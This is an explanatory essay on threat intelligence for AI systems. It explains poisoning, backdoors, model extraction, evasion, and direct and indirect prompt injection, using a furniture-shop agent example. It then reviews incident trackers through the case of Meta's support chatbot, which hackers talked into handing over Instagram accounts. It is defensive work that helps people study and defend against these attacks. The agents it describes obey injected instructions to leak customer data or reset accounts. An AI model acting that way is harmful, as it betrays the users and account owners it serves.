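# Threat intelligence for AI systems: how records of real attacks are collected, graded and used to choose security controls

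## What threat intelligence for AI systems covers

Threat intelligence for AI systems is checked and interpreted evidence about real attacks on AI models and the software around them, which defenders use to decide what to protect and how. The practice comes from ordinary computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) defines threat information as anything about a threat that might help an organisation protect itself. This information becomes threat intelligence once someone has analysed or enriched it enough to support a decision. For example, a list of suspicious internet addresses is information, and it becomes intelligence when an analyst finds that a fraud gang uses those addresses to attack shops running a particular program.

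In a hypothetical example, a furniture shop runs an AI agent, which is a language model with tools for carrying out tasks. The agent reads customers' email, looks up orders in a database, sends replies and issues small refunds. A fraudster could email the shop and include a line telling the agent to send back the addresses of the shop's last fifty customers.

That possibility is a threat. A threat model is a written account of who might try this, what they would want and how they would go about it. The shop's engineers can write one before any attack has happened. The vulnerability is the weakness the fraudster could exploit. Here, the agent may obey instructions in a customer's email, and its database account can open every customer's record. If the shop hires a tester who sends such an email to a realistic copy of the system and gets fifty addresses back, that is a demonstration. It proves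 that the attack works, but doesn't show whether any criminal has tried it.

A month later a real fraudster tries it. The agent drafts the reply, but a filter on outgoing mail blocks any message containing that many addresses, so the attack is a near miss. Without the filter, it would have been a security incident, an event that harms the confidentiality (roughly, whether data stay secret), integrity (whether data and behaviour stay correct) or availability (whether the system keeps running) of a system in real use. The filter is a control, meaning any technical or organisational measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. A stronger control would be a database account that can open only the record of the customer whose email the agent is handling.

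The email could have the same wording in the demonstration, the near miss and the incident. Only the sender and the outcome differ, so a record that omits either is poor evidence.

### What an attacker can reach

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into two environments, both of which attackers have ways to enter. Developers build and adjust the model in the training environment. In the operation environment, the finished model receives inputs and other software acts on its outputs.

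In training, the obvious target is the data. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. One result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of such attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes one practical way to poison data. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than the content itself, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what the next developer downloads. The furniture shop faces a similar problem on a smaller scale if it retrains its model on old correspondence, because its customers wrote part of that data.

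Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker can steal them by breaking into a server and copying the file that holds them. An attacker can also work out details of the model's structure or parameters without a break-in, by sending it many queries and analysing the answers. This is called model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used it on commercial language models to recover the size of the models' internal representation and one of their layers. Kiribuchi and colleagues note that extraction closely resembles distillation, a normal practice in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The two differ in intent and permission, and it may be impossible to determine either from a log of queries.

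Evasion happens while the model is in use. The attacker makes a small change to an input, often one a person would not notice, and the model misclassifies it. The standard examples involve images, such as an altered stop sign that a vision system identifies as a speed limit sign.

Attackers reach language models mainly through the prompt, which is all the text that the model receives. It usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents that the software has retrieved. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text or other content in the prompt that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker is the one using the system, and indirect if the instructions are in material that the model reads for someone else, like the fraudster's email. Vassilev and colleagues describe a more harmful email, which instructs the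 model to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list and so spreads like a computer worm.

The damage an injection can do depends on the agent's tools and credentials, which are the passwords and keys that give it access to other systems. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker can do anything that direct access to the same tools would allow. For the shop, that means assuming an attacker could access the customer database and issue refunds.

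Developers build much of the rest of the system from third-party packages, ready-made models and plugins. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with such a component, or publishes a malicious one, and waits for victims to install it. Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can carry executable code by design, as Kiribuchi and colleagues explain, so loading a downloaded model can give an attacker control of the machine. Formats such as Safetensors prevent this because they hold no code. They do not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves, and researchers have found backdoors that survive later retraining.

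Finally, threat intelligence covers the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests over a network. This software has the same kinds of bugs and faces the same kinds of attacks as other software. Both the NIST catalogue and the Japanese guide leave such attacks to conventional security. That is sensible when classifying AI-specific methods, but too narrow for threat intelligence, because a fraudster after the customer list will take whichever route works. Vassilev and colleagues themselves cite studies of real vulnerabilities that favour defending the data, models, software, network and storage together.

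### From a question to a decision

The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019) arranges the work as a cycle of direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, followed by improvement. Direction comes first because collecting without a specific question produces many alarming articles and little useful intelligence.

In the shop, direction might come from the head of customer service, who wants to know whether the agent can safely issue refunds without a person's approval. An analyst turns this into answerable questions: have attackers hijacked similar agents through email, and what did they get? Collection draws on the shop's own logs, published reports, warnings from suppliers and contacts at other shops. During processing, the analyst weighs each item's source, relevance and quality and removes duplicates, since ten news stories may go back to one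 blog post. Analysis covers how the attacks worked and whether the shop's agent has the same weakness. Dissemination gives each person the answer in a form they can use, such as a detailed pattern for whoever runs the mail filter and a paragraph for the head of customer service. She decides that refunds above a certain sum need approval. Some months later, somebody should check whether that helped.

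Sharing between organisations is useful because it allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to the security specialist Tony Sager. They also say that, before acting, a recipient should work out whether the information is correct, whether the threat is relevant, and what could go wrong by using the information or ignoring it. Victims share more when they can stay anonymous, but anonymous reports are harder to check because recipients may be unable to tell two independent reports from one that reached them twice.

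Threat intelligence doesn't replace basic defences. The UK government tells its departments to meet a minimum security standard before they spend money on threat intelligence, and this advice also applies to AI systems. For example, a shop that keeps no logs of its AI agent's actions has little use for a subscription to reports of attacks on other organisations' agents.

The cycle produces information at different levels of detail. An indicator of compromise is an observable trace of an attack, such as a network address, the subject line of a malicious email or the hash of a file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). A technique is a method, such as hiding instructions in an email that an agent will read. Indicators are easy to feed into a filter, but attackers can easily change them. The security analyst David Bianco's diagram, the Pyramid of Pain, ranks behaviour above these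 easily changed traces. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) summarises the rule: the higher up the pyramid a defender can detect an attack, the harder it is for the attacker to adapt. A fraudster whose email address is blocked by the shop can open another mailbox, but needs a new plan if the agent can no longer read customer records in bulk. This is one reason why MITRE ATLAS, a public register of attacks on AI, is organised by technique.

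Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) give examples of indicators for AI systems in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They list hashes of malicious model files that investigators found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, along with the repository names and a related network address. An exact hash stops matching if someone changes one byte of the file. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore suggest fuzzy hashing, a malware analysis technique that gives similar files similar fingerprints, but they leave designing and testing AI-specific indicators to future work. Indicators are less promising for prompt injection. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

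### What changes when the target is an AI system

Most of the cycle carries over to AI without much trouble. The evidence itself behaves differently, beginning with whether anyone can reproduce an attack.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an email that hijacks the shop's agent once may fail the next time. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working. An analyst who replays the email ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no success. A fraudster who sends it sixty times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of getting through at least once. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that a reported attack was false, and a useful report gives the number of attempts and successes along with the model version and settings. The need for repetition also helps defenders, because David C expects attackers to have to refine their attempts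 and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign.

AI systems also differ from ordinary software in how their flaws are repaired. A flaw found in ordinary software typically gets a public catalogue number called a CVE identifier, the maker issues an update, and defenders install it. Flaws in an AI system's serving software and packages are still handled this way, but prompt injection mostly is not. David C explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary between instructions and data. It receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training and clever formatting can make injection harder, but David C thinks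 there is a good chance that nothing will ever fully stop it. Vassilev and colleagues also find that current defences do not fully protect against it.

So when the shop hears of a new injection wording, it may have no patch to install, but it can still limit the damage. David C passes on a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. An agent reading a customer's email could then do only what the customer could do. Because this rule also covers wordings that nobody has invented yet, a report on what a hijacked agent was able to reach can be more useful to the shop than a copy of the text that hijacked it.

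The text can also disappear. If the agent follows a link to a page the attacker controls, the attacker can restore harmless content an hour later, and an investigator who visits the next day will find nothing. Vassilev and colleagues describe staged injections, where the opening text only sends the model to another page, so the evidence may be spread across several places that all change. Training data has the same weakness, since a web address in a dataset may serve different content over time. Dataset publishers can address this by releasing hashes of the original files for downloaders to compare. For a running agent, the nearest substitute is a record made at the time. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Without such a log, the shop might be able to prove that fifty addresses were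 leaked but never learn why. However, the log would contain customers' private messages, so the shop could not simply pass it on to other shops.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

The fraudster who hijacks the shop's agent is attacking an AI system. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a convincing fake invoice and sends it to the shop's bookkeeper is using AI to attack a person, and the shop might not own any AI. If the agent misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong customer, the AI has failed, but nobody attacked it. All three could appear in the news as "AI incidents", but tighter database permissions help prevent the hijacking, payment checks help catch the fake invoice, and better testing helps prevent the mistaken refund.

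A count that combines attacks on AI systems with accidents and scams that use AI can lead a defender to choose the wrong controls. For example, a tracker might record 100 events in one year, of which 70 are scams using AI, 25 are accidents and 5 are attacks on AI systems. The next year it records 140, and all of the increase comes from scams. A reader who sees only the totals learns that AI incidents rose by 40% and may buy protection for an AI agent, although recorded attacks on AI systems did not rise.

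Real collections mix these categories. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a count of 1,366 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2026. Its entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that caused a sudden market crash and a facial recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. None of those descriptions involves an attack on the AI system. The database's editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, whatever the cause. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) similarly files ethical and performance problems beside security flaws. One of its 2025 reports concerns a language model that gave biased sentiment ratings to a neutral sentence about the country where a film was shot. Krawczyk and colleagues rank the AI Incident Database among the most mature and reliable sources for threat intelligence on AI.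 That seems generous unless an analyst first selects the cases in which an attacker targeted AI.

Some cases are hard to classify. A criminal who tricks a chatbot into dropping its safeguards, then uses the malicious code it writes against a hospital, has both attacked an AI system and used one in an attack. Recording the two steps separately keeps both counts usable. Other cases are missing facts. If the shop's agent sends out fifty addresses and nobody kept the email that prompted it, the event could be an attack or an accident, so a tracker needs a way to record the cause as unknown.

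## How recorded attacks differ from theoretical threat models

Anderson reported in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021) that, by early 2021, researchers had written more than 2,300 papers in six years on the security of machine-learning models under attack. In a survey Anderson cited, almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. They may have been careless, but they may also have seen little reason to act on attacks they knew only from papers.

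### How people build a threat model

In research, a threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes these for the six most-studied attacks on AI. An attacker may want to make a model useless, make it wrong about particular inputs, copy it or expose its training data. Researchers also state whether the attacker knows the training data or the weights, and whether the attacker can alter training examples, submit inputs or see outputs.

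In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, while in a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and see the results. An attacker who can't access the model can still build a substitute, find an input that fools it, and hope that input also fools the real model.

The threat model for evasion is precise enough to write as mathematics. Suppose a classifier f gives an input x its correct label y. The attacker looks for an altered input x′, called an adversarial example, such that f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the researcher's limit on the size of the change. A white-box attacker can find one by computing a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the model's error, and nudging all the pixels in the direction that increases the error. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the "standard"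 test that grew out of this work, in which a model counts as robust if it still classifies a certain share of altered test inputs correctly. It was unclear how the test applied to deployed systems, even for vision.

An engineer builds a threat model for one system, usually starting with a list of assets, the things worth protecting. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts assets into five layers: data (including models, code and passwords), software, storage, servers and network. The furniture shop's list might include its customer database, its refund money and the agent's credentials.

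The engineer then traces the flow of data. Customers' emails and order records go into the agent's prompt, and the agent's output goes to customers and to the payment system. The emails deserve the most suspicion because strangers write them. Besides extracting addresses, a stranger could use an email to get a refund for an order that never existed or to make the agent send spam. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, recommends turning broad threats into concrete scenarios like these, then estimating the frequency and cost of each.

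### What a threat model leaves open

Estimating how often an attack will happen is the hard part. A threat model can show that an attack is possible if its assumptions hold, but not that anyone has a reason to carry it out or a cheap enough way to do it.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who alters a medical scan so that a model changes a patient's diagnosis. Somebody with enough access to do that undetected could more easily change the patient's written record. Similarly, malware authors trying to get past antivirus software don't need machine learning, because they can use off-the-shelf "packing" tools, which disguise a file's contents.

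Raff and colleagues also work out when a defence is worth its price. Their subject is robust models, which developers train to withstand adversarial examples. This training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust model loses z in accuracy, but gets attacks wrong no more often than anything else. If an ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ, the expected cost per input is:

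- ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
- robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

When both kinds of error cost the same, a robust model breaks even with the original at z = Ap, where z is the accuracy it gives up, A is the original model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. If the original is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, even before counting the cost of training. But if a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose about 48 percentage points of accuracy before it stops being worthwhile.

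So the decision depends heavily on how common attacks are and how much they cost, and studying the model's weaknesses reveals neither. Raff and colleagues estimate both by judgement, and put the rate of poisoning attacks close to zero. They also suggest replacing some of this judgement with measurement, by having experts carefully label a random sample of the model's inputs and using the results to set a probable upper limit on the rate of attacks.

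### Looking for real attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) investigated whether criminals use attack methods from research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computation. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

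In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. Apruzzese and colleagues examined these pages and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 of the evasive pages.

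This evidence is useful, but it would miss a skilled attacker whose page fooled the detector completely, because that page would have scored as harmless and never joined the uncertain pile. A finished page also rarely shows whether its maker computed a gradient or guessed. The researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their conference slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain more persuasively why attackers wouldn't bother. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attackers who send large numbers of queries, and the final verdict is delayed, so an attacker learns little from each attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted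 last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise, and a criminal might well prefer the quicker method. Yet researchers usually measure how demanding an attack is by counting queries. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of those 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

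Later papers have relied on this finding without adding much to it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite it in discussing software that looks for intruders in network traffic. The 2026 paper gives good reasons why gradient attacks are impractical there: outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and they can't freely change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. But its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradient attacks relies on the 2022 work rather than a new search.

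Grosse and colleagues asked whether outsiders have the access that the papers assume. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI filled out at least part of their 43-question survey.

| Attack | What papers assume | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Access to the model and its inputs | 4.1% give outsiders both |
| Black-box evasion | 100 to 1,000 queries in 8 of 11 papers | 4.8% allow that number; about 16% allow fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit |
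| Poisoning | Altering 10–30% of the training data in 13 of 16 papers | Fewer than 11% take that share of their data from public sources |

The survey doesn't justify ignoring these attacks. If evasion requires no access to the model, the share of respondents whose systems are exposed rises from 4.1% to 34.6%. Almost half of the respondents fine-tune models made by others, and someone who plants a backdoor in such a model doesn't need access to the victim's own data. The figures also cover only the access that organisations knowingly give to outsiders, so they leave out attackers who break in. The researchers did not recruit people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to a business like the furniture shop, which may have built its agent on another company's model.

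Practitioners report some attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier questionnaire by Grosse's group, described specific attacks to practitioners and asked whether these were relevant to their work and why. Grosse and colleagues later cited the group's earlier work for cases of poisoning and evasion in real use. Such reports are hard to verify, though. The answer categories included one for people who had encountered the threat, and others for people who had misunderstood it or confused it with another.

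### Comparing research with incident collections

Three papers from 2025 compare research with larger collections of incidents. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies under which 264 AI vendors accept reports of security flaws, and compared them with conference papers and the AI Incident Database. They extracted 1,130 incidents from the database but compared only the 320 or so that they could link to 47 of the vendors.

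Adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction accounted for more than half of the research papers. Model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10% of the incidents, while toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47%. Much of the gap arises because the database also covers harms that involve no attacker, so it is weak evidence that researchers study the wrong attacks. Piao and colleagues add that the database over-represents newsworthy events, and that companies may quietly fix technical flaws.

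Huwyler sorted 133 incidents from the same database, dated May to November 2025, into nine categories. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain problems for 7, which leaves 9 for the other six categories. Huwyler concludes that academics favour novel attacks while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice. The data can't support that conclusion for attacks on AI, because the "misuse" category combines prompt injection with deepfakes and disinformation. The paper is also inconsistent, since its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures.

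Foundjem and colleagues looked for threats missing from MITRE ATLAS, the public register of attacks on AI, and found 26 scenarios, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 14 from research papers. Several of the 12 are not attacks on AI. One is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, and another is a bank fraud in which criminals cloned a company director's voice. Two entries about Tesla's Autopilot seem to describe the same laboratory research. The list also includes some real finds, such as an attack in which Twitter users hijacked a bot built on the language model GPT-3 by typing instructions to it, without needing gradients.

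The paper also ranks attack methods and lists a gradient-based one among the most prevalent. Because 55 of the 93 threats in its full collection come from the research literature, the ranking partly measures what researchers like to write about. A defender who read it as a ranking of criminal activity would be badly misled.

The label "real-world" needs checking too. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases described that way, most of them from ATLAS. Only one was clearly a crime with a large loss. Fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Most of the others were academic experiments or weaknesses reported to the company. But they excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That makes sense in a study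 of adversarial machine learning, but it removes the simple kind of attack that real attackers seem to prefer.

### Should defenders follow the record?

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include both sides' costs, because attackers choose the cheapest method that works and defenders have limited money. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. The phishing company, for instance, would probably gain more from training its detector on the unfamiliar pages it keeps receiving than from making it robust against gradient-based attacks.

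A record describes attacks on past defences. If the company blocks the old tricks, phishing gangs will move to the next easiest method, and the change will appear in the record only after somebody has become a victim. Raff and colleagues, who advise most companies against robust models for now, accept this point. They expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest route eventually if a company improves only its standard security and ordinary accuracy. Their argument about model theft shows how attackers' incentives can change. They doubt that anyone would steal a translation model when building one is about as easy, but that reasoning is much weaker for a large language model that is very expensive to train.

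Preparation also takes time, so a defender who waits for incidents before starting could be years late. According to Piao and colleagues, academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and the first vendors to say explicitly that they would accept reports of such flaws did so in 2023. Some vendors may have accepted them earlier under general rules.

On one view, threat models and attack records are used to answer different questions. A threat model covers what an attacker with certain access could do, including things nobody has tried, while a record covers what attackers have done, to whom and with what result. A lack of recorded attacks would therefore be evidence of how attackers currently behave, but only weak evidence of how strong the system is.

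Few attacks using adversarial examples have been recorded despite the large body of research on them, but the research was right about the underlying weakness. In 2005, Lowd and Meek described how spammers could get past a filter by adding innocent words to their messages. Years later, outsiders found a way to make the antivirus product Cylance accept malicious files by inserting text taken from its list of trusted software. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the spam attack. A developer who took the 2005 research seriously would have had a warning that no incident record could have given.

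Gradients are also useful for testing a defence, even if criminals never compute them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses them to attack a malware detector. It accepts that a real attacker might try random changes and keep whichever worked best, but gradients find the important parts of a file with less searching. Testing only against known attacks can be very misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and got around seven of them with new techniques.

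The research predicted attackers' behavior much less accurately. It concentrated on tiny, calculated changes, while the phishing gangs in the 2022 study needed only old tricks and unfamiliar pages. The reply therefore holds, but the two methods have to be used together. Attack records keep a threat model's assumptions about attackers realistic, but they are of little help where a system's exposure is unusual. Antivirus software is the clearest example. Customers install it on their own computers, where an attacker can take it apart, so a white-box attack is realistic. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for antivirus software, although the Cylance case was a reported weakness with no confirmed criminal use.

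Suppose the furniture shop now lets a model approve refunds from photos of damaged goods. In theory, a customer could add an invisible pattern to a photo of an undamaged table so that the model sees a crack. Sending a picture of somebody else's broken table would be far easier. The shop should deal with that first, perhaps by asking customers to include a handwritten order number in the photo. It should also keep the photos and the model's scores, or it may never notice a more sophisticated attack.

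## How public incident trackers are built

Anyone who wants to know what attackers have done to AI systems will probably start with a public incident tracker, which is a maintained collection of records of real events. Editors or software decide which events belong in it, how to describe them and whether two news stories concern the same event. Trackers can therefore differ a lot. For example, three trackers recorded the same attack on Meta in 2026, but each gives it a different date.

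### From a news story to a record

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending an AI support assistant, which would be able to reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. By the end of May, hackers were saying they had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to change the email address on an account and then reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported these claims, which coincided with takeovers of accounts including those of Sephora and a senior Space Force official.

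The AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports like this one, but an editor first has to decide whether a story describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
3. Did that system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
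5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To judge causation, editors ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The Meta story meets this test because the assistant itself changed the email addresses. If a source describes a danger that hasn't yet led to harm, editors file it as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the database had a backlog of such reports two years after its launch, because only risks that had become events counted as incidents.

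The editor also checks whether the database already covers the event. The BBC reported the Meta attack too, and its article is filed under the same incident number as 404 Media's. A later lawsuit or regulator's finding would be filed there as well. The 1,366 incidents that Krawczyk and colleagues cite for March 2026 have 5,499 reports, about four each, so a count of reports partly measures press attention. Editors can also group a separate but very similar attack on the same system as a "variant" of an existing incident, so a trick that works on fifty victims may appear as one entry.

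The editor then fills in the core fields. These are the main ones in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510*:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Meta AI Support Bot Reportedly Enabled Takeovers of High-Profile Instagram Accounts |
| Date | 31 May 2026, with a note that this is approximate |
| Developer | Meta, plus general classes such as chatbot developers |
| Deployer | Meta, Instagram and hackers |
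| Harmed parties | Instagram users, Sephora, the Barack Obama White House account and others |
| Implicated systems | Meta's support chatbot, Instagram's account recovery system and others |
| Attached reports | 2 |

The hackers appear as deployers because this field covers anyone who deliberately used the system. A bigger problem for a security analyst is that no core field names the attack technique or the flaw behind it. The site suggests similar incidents, but it chooses them by comparing text. Its suggestions for *Incident 1556* in the AI Incident Database, a theft of cryptocurrency through the chatbot Grok, include a 2016 story about a badly balanced computer game.

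PointGuard AI's *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts*, from a tracker run by a security company, adds many of the missing details. The attacks began around 17 April. Meta said they affected at most 20,225 accounts, since some of the requests may have come from real owners. Because of a bug in a separate piece of code, nothing checked whether the new email address belonged to the account's owner.

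A defender who read only Incident 1510 might conclude that the chatbot was too easy to manipulate and buy a filter for manipulative messages. PointGuard's account suggests an ownership check outside the model instead, which would work however persuasive the attacker was.

### Correcting the record

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an incident by the event itself or, for a longer episode, by the first harm. If the April date is right, Incident 1510 should probably be dated six weeks earlier. One of the victims is also disputed. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but denied that the hacker had used this method. The incident's description still accurately calls the account a "reported" target, but the list of harmed parties includes it without that qualification.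 A researcher who downloads the fields and counts victims would miss the dispute.

To correct an entry, the editors can attach a report that adds important facts, rewrite the description if the essentials change, or remove the incident if the evidence no longer supports AI involvement. Atherton and McGregor also say that the database records public allegations and doesn't independently settle every factual claim, so an analyst should read the attached reports before acting on an entry.

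Corrections can't add attacks that the rules exclude. The furniture shop's near miss, in which a filter stopped the hijacked agent's email, is valuable evidence that the filter works. The database's editors would probably leave it out, because they don't count an event as a near harm if a built-in safeguard did its job. The event might qualify if a bank employee happened to notice a fraudulent refund and stopped it. The database is therefore a better source on controls that failed than on controls that worked.

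### Sorting the news by machine

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software for most of this work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

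The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor turns news articles into records. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the label given to most of its articles. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other fields from three articles. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning, and o3-mini checks whether any of them describes the same event.

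The OECD's entry for the Meta attack, *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), is dated 1 June. It has fields for the industry, the kinds of harm, the AI system's task and the business function, which is customer service. The furniture shop could use the business function field to find incidents at companies with similar chatbots, which is harder to do with the AI Incident Database's core fields. Neither set of fields gives the attack technique.

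The OECD's tracker handles later corrections poorly. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that anything published afterwards is likely to become a separate event. The summary also stays as o3-mini first wrote it. PointGuard's list dates the Meta attack to 8 June, so an article published that day with the figure of 20,225 accounts would have been too late to join the OECD's entry.

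The classification can also be wrong. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers flaws that the company Capsule Security found in AI agents from Microsoft and Salesforce. The summary names no victim, but the machine-written explanation treats the data theft as harm that had already happened. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs found a way for a malicious calendar invitation to make the browser's agent hand over files and passwords. Someone who read only the titles would easily mistake both entries for reports of crimes.

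The hazard category is even looser. Seven of seventeen entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* were warnings or advice about what AI might do. One of these, filed under "Physical (death)", was Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. None of the seventeen was an attack on an AI system. The monitor may be useful for following public debate about AI, but a security analyst has to discard most of its entries.

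### Classifying harms and causes

The AI Incident Database also supports more detailed classifications, called taxonomies, which people add after the basic record exists. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed one to identify harm from AI. CSET's definition on the AI Incident Database has four conditions: there must be an AI system, an entity, a harm event or "harm issue" (potential harm) that the entity experienced, and a direct link between that harm and the consequences of the system's behaviour. CSET's *Understanding AI Harms* describes a child who runs up a large bill by dialling a random number on a phone that contains an AI assistant. This doesn't meet the definition, because the assistant's behaviour didn't cause the call.

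An analyst can use the taxonomy to ask who was harmed, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI's behaviour led to it. The answers are fairly clear in the Meta case, since the chatbot changed the email addresses and people lost their accounts. But requiring a link to the AI's behaviour can exclude attacks in which the AI system is the target. If a thief copies a model's weights from a badly protected server, the theft is a serious attack on an AI system, but it fails CSET's test because the model's behaviour didn't cause it. Atherton and McGregor's causation test would probably exclude it too, which may be one reason the database contains few model thefts.

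The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is for finding the technical causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was for, which AI technology it used and why it failed. They can give each answer a confidence level and a supporting passage, which helps because news stories often leave out technical details. For Incident 1510, the goal would be account recovery, the method a language model and the failure a missing ownership check. An analyst could then look for other systems with the same goal and method and see whether they have the same flaw. GMF is less useful for describing the attacker because it was built to explain failures. The causes Krawczyk and colleagues give as examples are too little training data and concept drift, where the world changes after a model is trained.

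Neither taxonomy helps much when most of its fields are left blank. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records contained only the core fields. Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents and then stopped, so its classifications cover roughly a fifth of the incidents in the March 2026 count and none of the attacks from 2026.

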